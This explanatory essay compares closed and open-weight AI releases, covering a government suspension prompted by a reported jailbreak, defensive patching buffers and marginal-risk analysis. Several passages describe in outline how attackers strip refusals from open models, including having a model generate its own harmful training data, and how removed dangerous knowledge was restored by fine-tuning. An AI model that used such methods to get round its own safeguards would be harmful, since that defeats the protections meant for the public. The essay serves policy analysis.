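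| 6 months | Which safeguards apply? | Updated ones on the original; removable refusals on the follower (E) | None on the stripped versions in circulation (A) |
| 6 months | What can the developer undo? | Access to its own model, but not to the follower (E) | Nothing (E) |
| 2 years | Who can run it? | Perhaps nobody, if the developer has retired it; many companies offer equals (A) | Anyone, on cheaper hardware (A) |
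| 2 years | How faithful is it? | The equals match most skills, perhaps not all (A) | The original in full (E) |
| 2 years | Which safeguards apply? | Whatever each of those companies chose (A) | None that a determined user can't remove (A) |
| 2 years | What can the developer undo? | Access to its own model, which few people now need (A) | Nothing (E) |

Closed and open-weight releases differ most on the first day. If training costs keep falling by a factor of 3.5 a year, an equally capable model will cost about a twelfth as much to train after two years, and by then the developer's control over its own copy will do very little to keep the capability from spreading.

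A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take published weights back, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Some of them work for Zhipu, and the rest for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Zhipu is committed to open weights but still began its release of GLM-5.3 with a closed period. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got broader access and an API, and the company published the weights last.

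An attacker can strip an open model's refusals without having harmful examples to train on. Tse and colleagues cite research in which the attacker got the model to write them. Researchers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models after training, but others restored it by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving the dangerous text out of the pre-training data works much better because users can't reactivate what the model never learned, but they can still give the model that text in a prompt.

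### The order to suspend Fable 5

The roughly 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 began with a letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's launch. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

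Officials and Anthropic gave different reasons for the order. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details and that the company understood the real concern to be a jailbreak. The two explanations are consistent if officials feared that foreign spies would use the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found.

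The technical basis for the order is less clear. In July, members of a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He acknowledged that no other department had formally reviewed the order, and pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses models (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found even Fable's original safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government hasn't published an evaluation that would settle the matter.

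The order shows that officials can withdraw a closed model within hours, and they can also restore it selectively. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, while Fable remained unavailable. According to DW, he lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively. Published weights don't allow such selection. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) cites the 2023 release of LLaMA 1, which Meta tried to restrict to certain users, as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce.

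It is much less clear that the withdrawal made anyone safer, because withdrawing a model protects people from a capability only while nothing comparable is available elsewhere. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to reverse it, and Anthropic's tests suggested that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Four days into the suspension, Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.2, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* described Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for it. GLM-5.2 was weaker than the suspended model, but it was free and officials had no way to withdraw it.

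### Corrections, logs and the price of a copy

The filter that Anthropic added after the Amazon report applied to every Fable customer when service resumed. When it blocks a request, the customer gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic sets such filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and can widen or narrow that margin for all users at once.

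A developer of open weights can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that it helps only where people install it. Someone who wants the flaw will keep the old file. Open weights do let careful users repair their own copies without waiting for the developer. A provider's central fix matters most against people who would never apply it themselves.

Logs are harder to replace. Anthropic could count false accounts and exchanges because every request ran on its servers or a cloud partner's, whereas Moonshot can't see what people do with Kimi K3 on private machines. Tse and colleagues suggest that open-weight developers watch for abuse on comparable closed services and infer from it what people are doing with downloaded copies. But even with complete logs, a provider has to guess at intent, because a security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in the same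 program, as Kapoor and colleagues point out.

The last advantage is that a copier still has to pay for a base model and reinforcement learning, while someone who downloads open weights gets the results of both. Kapoor and colleagues give the cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models, at the cloud prices of early 2024:

3.3 million chip-hours × $1.80 = $5.9 million

Everyone who downloaded Llama 2 avoided that training cost, which is far higher for today's leading models. Running a very large model is expensive too, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the risk from the largest open models. But one skilled team can remove a model's refusals and publish the result, and anyone can then rent a machine to run it.

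### One open release is enough

These advantages all concern one developer's model. People who want to keep a dangerous capability rare have to worry about every developer that can build it, since a single open-weight release makes it available to everyone. The delay that closed release buys is therefore

delay = the smallest value of (m + h) among all developers

where m is how long a developer takes to match the leader and h is how long it then holds back its weights. Suppose one rival matches the leader after 2 months and never publishes. A second needs 4 months and publishes 6 months later, and a third needs 5 months and publishes immediately. The delay is 5 months, and the other companies' caution adds nothing to it. If the third company decided to hold its weights for a year, the delay would rise to 10 months.

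*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restricting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. If each capable developer had an independent 20 percent chance of publishing within a year, the chance that none published would be 51 percent with three developers (0.8³) and 11 percent with ten (0.8¹⁰). Real developers influence each other's decisions, but adding developers still makes a release more likely.

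Anthropic itself expects many other companies to build models of Mythos's class within six to 12 months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that governments have had more success limiting the spread of nuclear weapons partly because those depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Advanced chips are a bottleneck for training the newest models, but finished weights are a file that people can copy.

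So the difference between closed and open release is smaller than it looks from one company's position. But the leader's choice still matters. If the leader in the example had published its weights, the delay would have been zero. Its rivals would also have had a better base model and might have caught up with the leader's next model sooner.

### What defenders can do with a few months

A delay is useful if people prepare during it. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) calls this period an adaptation buffer. A new capability first appears in a few expensive closed models, which shows everyone what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders then have time to prepare before the capability becomes widely available.

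Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards to keep models that terrorists could misuse out of their hands indefinitely. She agrees about the danger but thinks their goal is impossible. A government can monitor the most advanced models because few companies can afford to train them. But helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of capability, and as costs fall, a model that capable may go from needing a world-class computing cluster to needing only a gaming chip in a couple of years. She compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to suspect anyone with a large plot of land.

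Toner supports limited restrictions that delay the spread of a capability. She also wants better forecasts so that defenders can start preparing earlier.

Anthropic tried to use the buffer to patch software. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2* reports the company's claim that Mythos had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic promised $100 million in free usage and a progress report after 90 days. If the buffer is the four to seven months that AISI estimated for cyber skills, 90 days is 43 to 75 percent of it.

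After a flaw is found, the people who maintain the program have to confirm it, write a fix and test that the fix breaks nothing, and then every user has to install it. Suppose Mythos reports 1,000 flaws in a large program whose maintainers can fix 20 a week. They would fix about 350 in four months and about 600 in seven. They could fix the most dangerous ones first, and AI could help write the fixes, but each user would still have to install them.

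In October 2026, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He notes reports that emergency responders were strained, which he reads as a sign that the system was working. He also expects the rise in discovered vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. Disclosure counts don't measure how much important software was patched before attackers reached it, and no other reliable measurement exists.

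A buffer of four to seven months gives organisations time for work they can begin immediately, such as updating exposed servers, turning on stronger login checks or rehearsing a recovery. It is too short for much of what Toner lists, including a universal flu vaccine and a large expansion of disease monitoring. She concedes that the strategy may fail if AI advances very fast or several new threats arrive together.

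The buffer can also end for one skill while it continues for another. SC Media reports that the security company Semgrep tested how well models find a common flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user may open a particular record. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent on a measure that combines the share of its reports that were right with the share of real flaws it found. The best Claude model, running in Anthropic's coding tool, scored 37 percent. But Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison said in July that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks.

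He added that in the company's tests, the surrounding software that directs a model to the parts of a program worth attacking had made more difference than the choice of model. Attackers could therefore get better results from models they have already downloaded. Toner warned that a discovery of this kind might cut a buffer short without any new release.

### What a release adds to existing risk

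Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that from closed models, older open models and ordinary tools. The table applies their six-step test to a hypothetical case in which Anthropic published the weights of Claude Opus 4.6, either at its launch in February 2026 or at the end of June, after GLM-5.2 had come out. The comparisons between models come from AISI's cyber tests.

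| Step | Weights published in February | Weights published at the end of June |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Criminals use the model to break into company networks | The same |
| Existing risk | Open-weight models are months behind | GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks |
| Existing defences | Anthropic's filters and bans, plus ordinary network security | The same, but neither filters nor bans reach private copies of GLM-5.2 |
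| Evidence of added risk | Attackers gain skills that no unmonitored model has | Little on short tasks; some on long attacks, where GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5 |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders have had no time with the model | Defenders have had four months |
| Uncertainty | The test networks had no active defenders | The same |

Releasing the same weights would have added a great deal of risk in February and much less in June. Even in June, the amount depended on the kind of attack.

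OpenAI faced this decision in August 2025, before it published gpt-oss-120b. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the company found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Publishing gpt-oss-120b made nearly the same knowledge available without a provider's filters. But DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models performed about as well, so the release added almost nothing to what they already offered.

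Marginal risk is a reasonable test for one release, but that choice of baseline makes it a poor test for a long series, because each developer can point to the last open release and say that its own adds little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases can add up. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5 percent over the one before, the total would rise by 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63).

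Kapoor and colleagues cautioned that their test doesn't weigh the risks of publishing a model against the benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. In 2024 they examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six lacked parts of the analysis the test requires. They found little added risk from automated searches for software flaws, but considerable added risk from sexual images of real people, which anyone could make with a modified open model. The finding about software flaws predates the models of 2026 and may no longer hold. The sexual images show that an open model can do serious harm without being at the frontier.

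### What closed release costs everyone else

Advocates of open weights object that closed release makes outsiders rely on what the developer tells them. Some research on how a model works internally requires direct access to its weights. Scientists also need a model to stay the same so that others can repeat their experiments, and Kapoor and colleagues complain that closed developers regularly retire their models. Safety filters may also stop researchers from using a closed model to simulate how people behave online, including abusive behaviour.

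A provider could partly answer this objection by giving vetted researchers deeper access, but it would still choose whom to admit, and an independent critic might not qualify. Researchers can examine published weights without permission, but the weights don't reveal the training data needed to trace the source of a bias.

Closed release also gives a few companies the power to decide what a widely used model may say or do. Anyone who disagrees with those rules can only ask the provider to change them, whereas they could modify an open model themselves. Businesses that depend on a single closed model share its faults, and they can lose access to it without warning. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, written for professional firms, cites the Fable suspension as a reason not to rely on one model for critical work.

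That suspension gave a government the same power. The Commerce Department acted through a private letter to one company, which the administration had put on a national security blacklist earlier in the year after the company refused certain military uses of its models. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Anyone who can quickly withdraw a dangerous model can also withdraw a harmless one, so foreign customers have particular reason to prefer weights that nobody can switch off.

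Open weights would only partly reduce this concentration. They let more companies compete to build products and adapt models to neglected languages, and hospitals and banks can run them without sending private data to a provider. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights would do much to reduce concentration among suppliers of advanced chips and computing power. Developers of open models also get less user feedback than closed providers do, which makes it harder for them to keep improving their models.
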